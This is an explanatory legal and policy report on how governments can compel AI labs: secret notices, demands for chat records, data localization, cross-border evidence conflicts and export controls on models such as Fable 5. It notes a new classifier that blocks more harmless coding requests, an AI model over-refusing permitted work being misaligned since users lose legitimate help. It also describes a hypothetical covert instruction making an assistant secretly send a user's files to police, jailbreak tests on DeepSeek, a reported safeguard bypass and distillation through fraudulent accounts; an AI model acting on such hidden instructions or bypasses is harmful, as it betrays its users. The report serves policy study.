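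A British notice could very likely require a lab to be able to hand over stored chats, but it is much less likely that a notice could require the lab to store them. Under a separate power, the data retention notice, the government can make companies keep records of who communicated, when, where and how for up to 12 months, but not records of what they said. The list of capabilities in the 2018 regulations concerns carrying out warrants, and nothing in it clearly requires a company to keep everyone's conversations in case police want them later. A lab that deletes chats immediately could probably keep doing so.

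Live monitoring of a suspect fits the regulations closely, because they call for near-real-time delivery. It would also be technically simpler for most labs than for Apple, since a model has to read a user's words to answer them. The same power is a poor basis for scanning everybody's chats for signs of crime, because it is limited to one in 10,000 users.

Encryption matters only for services that prevent the operator from reading what users write. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, runs AI requests on servers designed so that Apple cannot see the requests. If a lab built something similar, the British government could argue that the lab had applied the protection and must keep a way around it. Apple's case raises a similar question about whether the act allows this. The lab would be safer if its customers did the encrypting, because a notice covers only protection applied by the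 company or on its behalf.

A **silent change to the assistant** is the most troubling possibility. Suppose Larch's assistant can read a user's email and files, and police want it to send them copies of certain documents without telling the user. Under British law, warrants can authorize interference with equipment, which usually means hacking. A notice can require a company to maintain the capability for such interference to obtain communications "or any other information". A hidden instruction to the assistant might count as interference. Privacy International has long read the notice powers broadly, and argued in its response to a Home Office consultation that a notice could require a company to send out false security updates.

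Two limits would help Larch. The interference must serve to obtain information, so the government could not use the power to make the assistant give a suspect bad advice, or to remove a refusal because ministers disliked it. British courts also cannot enforce this kind of notice against a company abroad, though this second limit would be little help to a lab such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

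The Australian wording covers a silent change even more clearly. Agencies can seek help with modifying a service's characteristics and with concealing that anything covert has happened. The ban on systemic weakness would probably not prevent a change that affected only one suspect's account.

That ban might not protect a model's safety training either. It applies to "electronic protection", which the act defines as including authentication and encryption. A trained refusal to write malware is neither, although a lab could argue that "including" leaves room for other safeguards. An agency would still have to show that weakening the refusal was reasonable, proportionate and useful for a purpose such as investigating serious crime, which would be hard if the change affected every user. No court in Britain or Australia has ruled on any of these uses.

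### What police and courts have demanded so far

The known demands on AI labs are for records, not for changes to a model. In one American child abuse investigation, made public in October 2025, a suspect told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT. Investigators then obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account that sent them. The warrant was unusual because police usually identify a suspect first and then request his messages.

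OpenAI received 71 government requests for user information in the second half of 2024, according to its transparency report, and disclosed data from 132 accounts. That is very few for a service that then had about 300 million weekly users. Google was receiving more than 200,000 requests every six months across all its products. The OpenAI figure is two years old, and the number of requests has probably grown since. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post investigation that found a growing number of Americans whose chats had become public in court. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) warns that these conversations generally lack the legal privilege that protects what a client tells a lawyer.

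The order that affected the most users came from a copyright lawsuit. In May 2025 the judge hearing the New York Times' case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had promised to erase such chats within 30 days. The order exempted some business customers but covered most ordinary users, and it lasted until September. An American court could suspend a lab's deletion promise for months without relying on a surveillance law.

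### Whether investigators should have a way in

The British government argues that a company should not be able to put evidence beyond the reach of a judge. A spokesperson quoted by Martin pointed out that judges can already authorize searches of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and said that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, which should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies". The government also says that Apple had helped police for years, and that the notice merely preserves that ability. This is a fair description of ordinary iCloud accounts, but for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to regain access that it had deliberately given up.

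The security objection is that a company cannot build a way in that only honest investigators will use. Privacy International warns that hackers would exploit it and that other governments would demand the same access. The risk of hacking is real. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several US telephone companies and copied information that the companies had collected for court-ordered wiretaps.

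This objection is weaker against a warrant for ordinary chatbot conversations. The lab can already read them, so handing over one suspect's chats creates no new weakness, though it intrudes on privacy. The objection is much stronger against a tool for secretly altering an assistant. A thief or corrupt employee who obtained the tool could use it against any customer, and many customers let their assistants read their email and run programs. Once Larch had built the tool for Britain, it could no longer tell other governments that it had no such ability.

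## What if two states claim the same data?

A lab can usually obey laws about where it keeps data by storing data separately in each country. But this does not stop other governments from demanding the data, because American and European authorities both claim data that a company controls abroad. A true conflict arises when one state orders a lab to hand over a conversation and another forbids it. Judges tend to enforce their own country's order, although American courts weigh the foreign law first.

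### Laws that keep data at home

Data localization laws take three main forms. Some make a company keep a copy of certain data in the country but let other copies go abroad. Others forbid copies abroad. A third group lets data leave only after the company meets certain conditions or gets approval.

Russia began with something close to a local-copy rule. From September 2015, companies that collected Russian citizens' personal data had to store it in a database in Russia, but they could then copy it abroad. Russia blocked the networking site LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply. A stricter amendment, in force since July 2025, forbids companies to use foreign databases when they collect the data. They may still send it abroad afterwards if they notify the regulator. A chatbot that saved a Russian user's personal details first in Virginia would break this rule even if it copied them to Moscow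 a second later.

India has required payment companies to store payment data only in India since 2018. Its general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination. Rules published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties under the act. The rules also let the government order the most significant data handlers to keep specified kinds of data in India, and let it set conditions on giving Indians' data to foreign states. The government could use those conditions to the same effect as a blocking statute without parliament passing a new law.

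China relies mainly on approval before data is exported. Its Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and "important data" in the country, and to pass a government security assessment before exporting it. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021, applied export restrictions to other companies too. Regulators relaxed the thresholds in 2024. With some exemptions, a company now needs the assessment if it sends abroad non-sensitive personal information about more than a million people in a year. If the information covers between 100,000 and a million people, the company can instead sign a standard contract or obtain a certificate.

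China enforces these rules against foreign companies. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cites a September 2025 penalty against Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval.

Each country's rules mainly cover data about its own people, so a lab could in principle obey all three countries at once by storing each country's data separately.

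### What labs offer in response

Labs and cloud companies sell several arrangements to customers who worry about foreign access.

| Arrangement | What stays in the region | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Regional storage | Saved conversations and files | The model may process requests elsewhere, and the lab can usually open the saved copies |
| Regional processing | The computing that produces each answer, and usually the saved data too | The lab's home state can order it to retrieve whatever it can reach |
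| Model run on the customer's own machines | Everything | The customer's government can demand the data, and any flaws in the model remain |

OpenAI has offered business customers data storage in Europe since February 2025. This satisfies many localization rules, but an American company still runs the machines. Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

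The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 partly because of this worry. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which draws on two closed workshops with officials, companies and researchers, describes four levels of assurance in the proposal, from basic storage in the region to full European ownership and control. Some participants argued that only European ownership frees a customer from American law, since contracts and portable data do not change who can give the provider orders. Others objected to the cost and to relying on European providers that cannot yet offer comparable capacity. The argument for ownership is legally sound, but the cost is hard to justify for data that no foreign prosecutor is likely to want.

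A customer can avoid the lab's servers by downloading a model and running it locally. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that this stops data from flowing to China but does not fix weaknesses in the weights. In 2025 an American government testing center ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines and tried 17 well-known jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around a model's refusals. The models complied with 94 to 100 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models. A company that runs a model locally to protect its data may have to build its own safeguards.

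### Orders that follow the company

The American rule grew out of a warrant that US investigators served on Microsoft in 2013 for a customer's emails, which the company stored in Ireland. A federal appeals court decided in 2016 that the warrant could not be used to obtain them. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the *CLOUD Act*, which requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

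Under the act, prosecutors must still show a judge probable cause and get a warrant to obtain the contents of a conversation. The act probably covers chatbots, for the reasons Pfefferkorn gives. It does not define "control", but a lab would struggle to deny controlling a wholly owned subsidiary's files if the lab's own engineers can open them.

The European Union now has a similar power. Since August 18, 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let judicial authorities in one member state send orders directly to a service provider established or represented in another. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) explains that the orders apply wherever the data is stored, and that a company that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to McCann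 FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, and can extend this by 30 days. Denmark does not take part in the regulation.

A lab could dispute whether the regulation covers its chatbot. The regulation applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that process users' data if storage is a defining part of what they offer. A chatbot with a searchable archive of old conversations fits the second description much better than one that deletes each conversation when the user closes it.

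Enforcement may be uneven at first. DFRLab reports that the Commission opened proceedings in March against 22 member states that had not fully passed the companion legislation. Ireland, where most large foreign technology companies have their European base, passed its law only on July 15.

### Laws that forbid the handover

An American lab may be legally unable to obey a European order for user data. The US Stored Communications Act lets a provider give a foreign government basic records, such as the name on an account, but generally forbids it to disclose the contents of communications. If a French court ordered the lab to hand over a suspect's chats, the lab might have to either pay a European fine or break American law.

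Under the e-Evidence Regulation, the lab can object within 10 days that an order conflicts with another country's law. If the issuing authority insists, a court in the issuing country weighs the two states' interests and the penalties the lab faces, then upholds or cancels the order. The lab does not have to comply in the meantime, but the court may still require the lab to break American law.

The CLOUD Act removes this conflict for countries that sign an executive agreement with the United States. Their authorities may then request communications directly from American providers in cases of serious crime, and American authorities get matching access. An order must identify a specific person, account or device, and cannot target Americans or anyone in the United States. An agreement cannot require providers to be able to decrypt data or prevent them from decrypting it.

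Only two agreements exist. Lawfare reports that the British one took effect in 2022 and the Australian one in 2024, and that Canada is still negotiating. Talks with the EU were well advanced before the American administration changed in 2025, but participants in DFRLab's May workshop described them as frozen for political reasons.

European law also restricts how companies answer American orders. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data may be recognized or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement. A company may still use the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a foreign order does not by itself justify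 disclosure. A company needs a legal basis for the disclosure and, separately, a valid ground for the transfer. Where a treaty provides for cooperation between governments, a company in the EU should generally refer the foreign authority to that treaty.

China's prohibition is simpler and stricter. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving any data stored there, personal or not, to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without the Chinese authorities' approval. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its business license. The maximum fine for refusing to help Chinese agencies under Article 35 is one-tenth as large.

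### How American judges weigh a foreign law

American courts can order a company to produce documents even if handing them over is a crime in another country. The leading case, *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), concerned two French aircraft makers whose plane had crashed in Iowa. They argued that a French blocking statute forbade them to give evidence except through the channels set by treaty. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not take away an American court's power to order production.

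Judges must still consider comity, the respect that one country's courts owe another country's laws and interests. The Supreme Court listed five factors:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the party could get it another way
- whose important interests would suffer more, those of the United States if the company refused or those of the foreign state if it complied

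Many lower courts also consider the likely punishment abroad and the company's good faith. France has rarely prosecuted anyone under its statute, so American judges often give it little weight.

A company can also argue that a foreign state compelled its actions. This foreign-compulsion defense worked for the vitamin C manufacturers, because Chinese law had required them to fix prices, but it is less reliable against an order for evidence. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that a trial court was wrong to dismiss a Swiss company's lawsuit over its failure to produce bank records that Swiss criminal law barred it from disclosing. The company had tried in good faith to get permission. But the Chinese banks that defied an American subpoena faced fines of $50,000 a day.

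The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change an order for a customer's communications. The customer must not live in the United States or be a "United States person", which includes citizens and permanent residents. Disclosure must also create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States. The court may grant the request only if disclosure would actually break that law and the interests of justice favor the provider. It considers factors much like those in *Aérospatiale*, along with the customer's ties to the United States and the provider's likely punishment.

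A provider worried about German or Chinese law cannot use this procedure, because neither country has an agreement. The provider can still object under the ordinary comity analysis, which the act preserves, but it cannot rely on the act's rule that it may withhold the data while the court decides.

### China's new blocking rules

A blocking statute is more persuasive to foreign judges if the state that passed it is willing to punish people who violate it. The EU has had one since 1996, aimed at American sanctions on countries such as Cuba. China adopted a much broader one, Decree 835, on April 7, 2026, as White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* describes. It lets the Ministry of Justice declare a foreign measure improper, after which nobody may carry out the measure or help others do so.

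China can put foreigners who take part in such a measure on a "Malicious Entity List". It can freeze their assets, fine them, and stop Chinese companies from trading or sharing data with them. Chinese companies and citizens harmed by someone's compliance can also sue for damages in Chinese courts, as Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains. On May 2, China's commerce ministry used older rules to forbid compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil.

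China first used Decree 835 in a dispute over emails. In April 2024 the European Commission raided the European offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, because it suspected that Chinese subsidies were distorting competition. The Commission demanded 21 employee mailboxes stored on the parent company's servers in China, according to Van Bael & Bellis (2026), a law firm that appeared in the case. Nuctech's European subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand. They argued that the Commission had broken international law, that they could not reach the mailboxes, and that Chinese law forbade access to them, according to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024). A&O Shearman's *EU foreign subsidy regulation general court refuses to suspend* lists Article 36 among the laws they cited. In August 2024 the court's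 president refused their request.

On May 15, 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Justice declared the European Commission's demand for Nuctech's data improper. A company in this position now risks penalties in China if it obeys the Commission and fines in Europe if it refuses. Mei (2026) argues in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that EU law has no foreign-compulsion defense, because companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot normally use another country's rules as an excuse. The Commission could also treat a refusal as evidence that Nuctech received subsidies. The General Court heard the main case in April, and it was still undecided after China's announcement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*.

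China made a second declaration on August 19, over the Commission's investigation of the online retailer JD.com. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* notes that the ministry did not identify which requests were unlawful, so a company has to guess what it may hand over. Chinese companies and citizens can apply for an exemption, but no public precedent shows how the ministry would decide. By then China had not publicly used its strongest tools under the decree, including the Malicious Entity List. Mei expects enforcement to be largely symbolic against European companies with no assets in China, but a lab with Chinese customers, investors or suppliers has much more to lose.

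### One order followed to its end

Suppose Larch, the invented lab, is based in California and serves Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, which keeps their chats on servers in Frankfurt. American prosecutors investigating a fraud obtain a warrant for a Berlin user's chats and serve it on Larch's headquarters.

If the prosecutors had sent their demand to the Irish subsidiary, Article 48 of the GDPR would have applied, and the subsidiary should generally have referred them to a treaty. The EDPB says the article does not cover an order served on a parent company in its own country. But when the subsidiary sends the chats to California, that transfer must satisfy the rest of the GDPR.

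The matter may end quickly if Larch has nothing to hand over. The user might have deleted the chats, and Larch might have erased its copies before the warrant arrived. Larch cannot erase them afterwards to avoid complying.

The prosecutors might also agree to withdraw the warrant and ask European authorities for the chats under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Those authorities would then collect the evidence under their own law, which would remove the conflict. These requests can take months, so prosecutors in a hurry are unlikely to agree.

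If the prosecutors insist and Larch complies, it may still have obeyed both countries' laws. The EU has decided that personal data is sufficiently protected when it goes to American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. This "adequacy decision" could provide a ground for sending the chats to Larch's headquarters, depending on the decision's scope. Larch would also need a legal basis for the disclosure, which would be harder to find. The EDPB accepts a company's own "legitimate interests" as a basis only in exceptional circumstances, and has concluded before that a user's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties.

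If a European regulator decided that Larch had no legal basis, it could fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The adequacy decision may not last either, because it relies on the independence of the US Federal Trade Commission, and the Supreme Court recently gave the president more power to remove the agency's commissioners. According to DFRLab, the EDPB has asked the European Commission to assess whether the framework still works.

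The regulator might never hear of the case. An American court can forbid Larch from telling the user about the warrant. The CLOUD Act lets a provider under such a gag order inform the user's government only if that government has an executive agreement with the United States, and Germany does not have one.

Larch could instead ask the American court to cancel the warrant on grounds of comity. It would have to show that European law forbids the transfer, that a regulator is likely to punish it, and that the treaty route would produce the chats in time. The prosecutors would reply that a fine is only a possibility and that Germany also has an interest in stopping fraud. Larch would probably lose. It could then hand over the chats, or refuse and be held in contempt, with fines that might grow daily until it complied or won on appeal.

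Larch's chances would be somewhat better if the user lived in London, because Britain has an executive agreement. It could then use the CLOUD Act's procedure. Larch would normally have to preserve the chats, but would not have to hand them over until the court decided.

Larch could keep the same written policy throughout if it had promised only to store European chats in Europe. But if it had also promised to keep them from American courts, a single warrant could force it to break that promise.

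### DeepSeek's servers in China

European regulators faced a different problem with DeepSeek, which had no European subsidiary and stored users' chats in China. Italy's privacy regulator asked the company about its data on January 28, 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The regulator found that Italians could still use the website, and on January 30 it banned the company from processing their data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes the investigations that followed across Europe.

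The regulators disagreed with DeepSeek about whether European law applied, but some may have relied on the wrong part of it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner accused the company of unlawfully transferring personal data to China, stressing the lack of an adequacy decision and the risk that Chinese authorities could access the data. Christakis argues that DeepSeek does not legally transfer data when a user in Berlin types directly into a service run from China. Under the EDPB's guidance, the transfer rules do not apply to this kind of direct collection.

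DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements. It must have a legal basis for using the data, tell users what it does with their data, and keep the data secure. Regulators probably have a better argument under the security requirement, because they can consider the risk of access by Chinese agencies without having to prove a transfer. DeepSeek also had to appoint a representative in the EU, which it did only in late May 2025, after the Greek regulator took action.

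Storing data in China could also obstruct European investigators. If a European prosecutor ordered DeepSeek to produce a suspect's chats, Article 36 would forbid the company from handing them over without Chinese approval. The order would create the same conflict as the Commission's demand for Nuctech's mailboxes, but the prosecutor would have no local subsidiary to fine.

Berlin's commissioner instead reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Both companies declined to remove it. Italy's ban was still in force in January 2026, and DeepSeek was still storing European users' data in China. Christakis and Raj credit the regulators with keeping DeepSeek's market share in the West low, although competition from established American chatbots probably contributed. Worldwide, downloads rose 960% in the nine months after DeepSeek released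 its R1 model.

South Korea's regulator got much more cooperation from DeepSeek. The company suspended its service there, let users opt out of having their data used for training, stopped sending data to another Chinese company, and resumed service within ten weeks. Christakis attributes this partly to the Korean regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

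## Can a state stop a lab from serving other countries on equal terms?

A state can forbid a lab on its territory from giving foreigners a model, or require a license first. The United States did this to Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026, and in October China published a draft that would require licenses for sending some AI technology abroad. Neither country now generally requires a lab to get a license to answer foreigners' questions online, but American officials have shown that they can impose that requirement on a particular lab overnight.

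### What counts as an export

The main American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover goods such as AI chips, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so emailing a design file to Toronto is an export, just as shipping a machine there is. Whether the exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose.

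An export can also happen inside the United States. If Larch, the invented lab, shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. This rule matters a lot to AI labs because many of their researchers are foreign.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that a government might try to control: the model weights, the model's answers, and any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are a file that someone can copy and send. Larch exports its weights if it puts them on a server in Frankfurt. But when a user in Frankfurt sends a question to Larch's servers in California, the weights stay in California and only text crosses the border.

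An answer might still be an export if it contained controlled information, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. But export law has traditionally not restricted foreigners' use of software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to remote use. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use.

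Export rules also exempt most published material, so once a lab lets anyone download its weights, it generally needs no license to send them to a particular country.

### The American control on weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export rules, first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips, created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A lab would have needed a license to send such weights almost anywhere, with an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries. The entry covered only the weights, so a lab could have kept answering queries from abroad.

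The control never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was only a first step and that the rule was still in the federal regulations a year later. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including entry 4E091, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

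### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it used an "is informed" letter rather than the entry for weights. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular activity. The legal journal Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had often sent these letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

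The letter became public on June 16, and its legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. But the letter applied to every foreign national and to companies incorporated outside the United States. It also did not explain which military intelligence uses the two models would serve.

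The letter also relied on the assumption that using a model counts as receiving it. A deemed export requires the company to "release" technology to a foreigner, and BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay answers that the rules already exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from one to its source code.

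The essay's argument about ordinary users is stronger than the government's. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so it might justify a limit on bulk use, but it cannot justify requiring a Canadian to get a license to ask for help with a spreadsheet. The government's case is much stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly. Even there, Rozenshtein warns that the order could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

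That problem was a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it made a cyberweapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested other models on the same examples. Several weaker ones found the same software flaws, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. If the tests are right, the order denied foreigners access to Fable 5, but they could still use other models to find these flaws and write this attack. But the tests cover only the reported examples, and officials may have feared that the same bypass would unlock something worse.

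The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. A week later, before any court had decided whether access is an export, the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed a license. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, to search its models for security risks and deal with any it found, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

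Fable 5's safeguards stayed the same in every country, but the US government had effectively set them. The classifier that Anthropic added before the relaunch blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Programmers in every country now get those extra refusals because of a dispute between Anthropic and Washington.

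The government first approved restoring access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a group of American organizations on June 26. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about restoring it to other partners, both American and foreign. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A lab can legally decline such a request, but it would do so knowing what had happened to Anthropic.

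### What American law restricts in December 2026

No published American rule now applies specifically to model weights, and none requires a license to let foreigners in general use a model. Sanctions still bar most business with countries such as Iran and North Korea, and the regulation cited in the June letter still restricts exports for military intelligence in certain countries. BIS can send another "is informed" letter at any time. Since these letters are confidential, a lab could be subject to one without its customers knowing.

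The November 2026 rule that removed entry 4E091 also created a new control on remote access to chips, rather than models. A data center needs a license for advanced chips if it will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parents are based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that already provide this much to such companies must get a license within 90 days.

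The rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips in third countries because they cannot import them. Its effect on an American lab that answers a Chinese company's queries from a data center abroad is less clear. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" such a company, and a very large customer might conceivably reach the threshold through queries alone.

The same rule makes it harder to host models locally in some countries. It requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. A lab that promised all five countries a locally hosted service would, for now, find it easiest to use an American host.

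### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue (Ministry of Commerce, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

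The catalogue has two tiers. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a license to export restricted ones. The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

The draft's reported thresholds for large models include 10^26 training operations or 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The American diffusion rule also used 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so it would have been well below both thresholds.

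Foreigners could still use even those systems online. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposed controls cover deploying restricted models abroad but exclude access through websites, apps and APIs (connections that let other companies' software send requests to a model). The American letter had treated this kind of access as an export four months earlier.

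China's ministry said that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. Exempting online access is consistent with that aim. A criminal abroad could ask for malware through an API as easily as on a local copy, but a lab that runs the model in China can watch for such requests and block them, and the Chinese state can order it to. The lab and the state have less control over a copy on somebody else's server.

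The draft restricts open releases less than private transfers. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption would not by itself cover the first release of a new model, because the model is not public until then. The first release is also the government's last practical chance to intervene, because nobody can recall weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

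As of December 5 there was no report of a final list. The public comment period ended on November 15. But a duty to register exports has been in force since October 16 and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies to the technologies on the draft list, including exports that had begun but were not complete on that date. A company must register before it:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad
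- licenses Chinese technology for use abroad
- lets a foreign entity become the technology's owner or actual controller
- does anything else for which the ministry explicitly requires registration.

The company must identify the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the deal's value. Like the American "is informed" letter, the catch-all at the end of the list lets officials extend the duty by notice, but it triggers registration rather than a license requirement.

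On October 22 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. The announcement requires companies to file information and does not mention approval, so some headlines overstated this by calling it clearance, including Stan's (2026) *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The two registrations suggest that the interim system has not stopped open releases, but they don't show how officials would treat a license application for a model above the thresholds.

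The exemption for online access may not last either. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The October draft did not include such a limit for online services.

| What the lab does | United States, December 2026 | China, if the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from abroad | Usually no license, but the June letter required one | Exempt |
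| Sends closed weights to a foreign host | An export; license depends on destination, recipient and use | License needed if the technology is restricted; no export if it is prohibited |
| Publishes weights for anyone to download | Published weights are generally exempt | Already public technology is exempt; other open-source exports get simpler licensing |

### Countries that labs exclude themselves

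Labs also refuse foreign customers when no law requires it. Anthropic's 2025 rule on Chinese-owned firms is stricter than American export law. BIS's ownership rule covers only affiliates of companies on certain government lists, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until January 10, 2027. A Singaporean software company whose Chinese parent is on no list can therefore lose access to Claude under Anthropic's contract, even though no American law requires it.

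OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that eligible business customers in China could still use them through data centers outside China.

These limits are hard to enforce. The think tank R Street Institute notes that a cloud service knows its users mainly by an email address, an IP address and a registration form, and that anyone can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. An American user can also forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

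Resellers profit from this weakness. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It said that labs got around its ban on China through commercial proxy services, which open many accounts and resell access, and that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic has an interest in publicizing these cases because it supports tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot check how it traced the accounts to particular labs. But it is well placed to count suspicious accounts on its own service.

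A customer who buys access from a reseller may get the same model, with the same refusals and classifiers, as a customer in Chicago, but other safeguards work less well. The lab sees the reseller's account and may not know who is using it. Banning the account does little to stop a determined user, who can move to another one. Honest customers are also worse off, because the reseller can read their conversations and they have no contract with the lab under which to complain.

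A lab with an exclusion rule can therefore still have users in the excluded country, and know less about them than about its ordinary customers. This alone doesn't justify opening the service to everyone, because the rule probably still reduces use. Resold access takes effort and money and can disappear without warning, which is a problem especially for large companies that need a reliable supplier.

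### The same rules for unequal services

None of these restrictions requires a lab to change its usage policy. In June, Anthropic could have kept the same ban on cyberattacks for every customer while the government decided who could use Fable 5. A policy can have the same rules everywhere even if customers in one country get the newest model and customers in another get last year's.

That difference matters most when a new model is much better at defending against attacks. If only American banks could use Mythos 5 to search their software for flaws, a bank in Lisbon would be less protected than its American competitors even though it followed the same rules. Building a product on the newest model would also be risky for foreign customers, since they could lose access within hours. During the June suspension, both foreign and American customers had to use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

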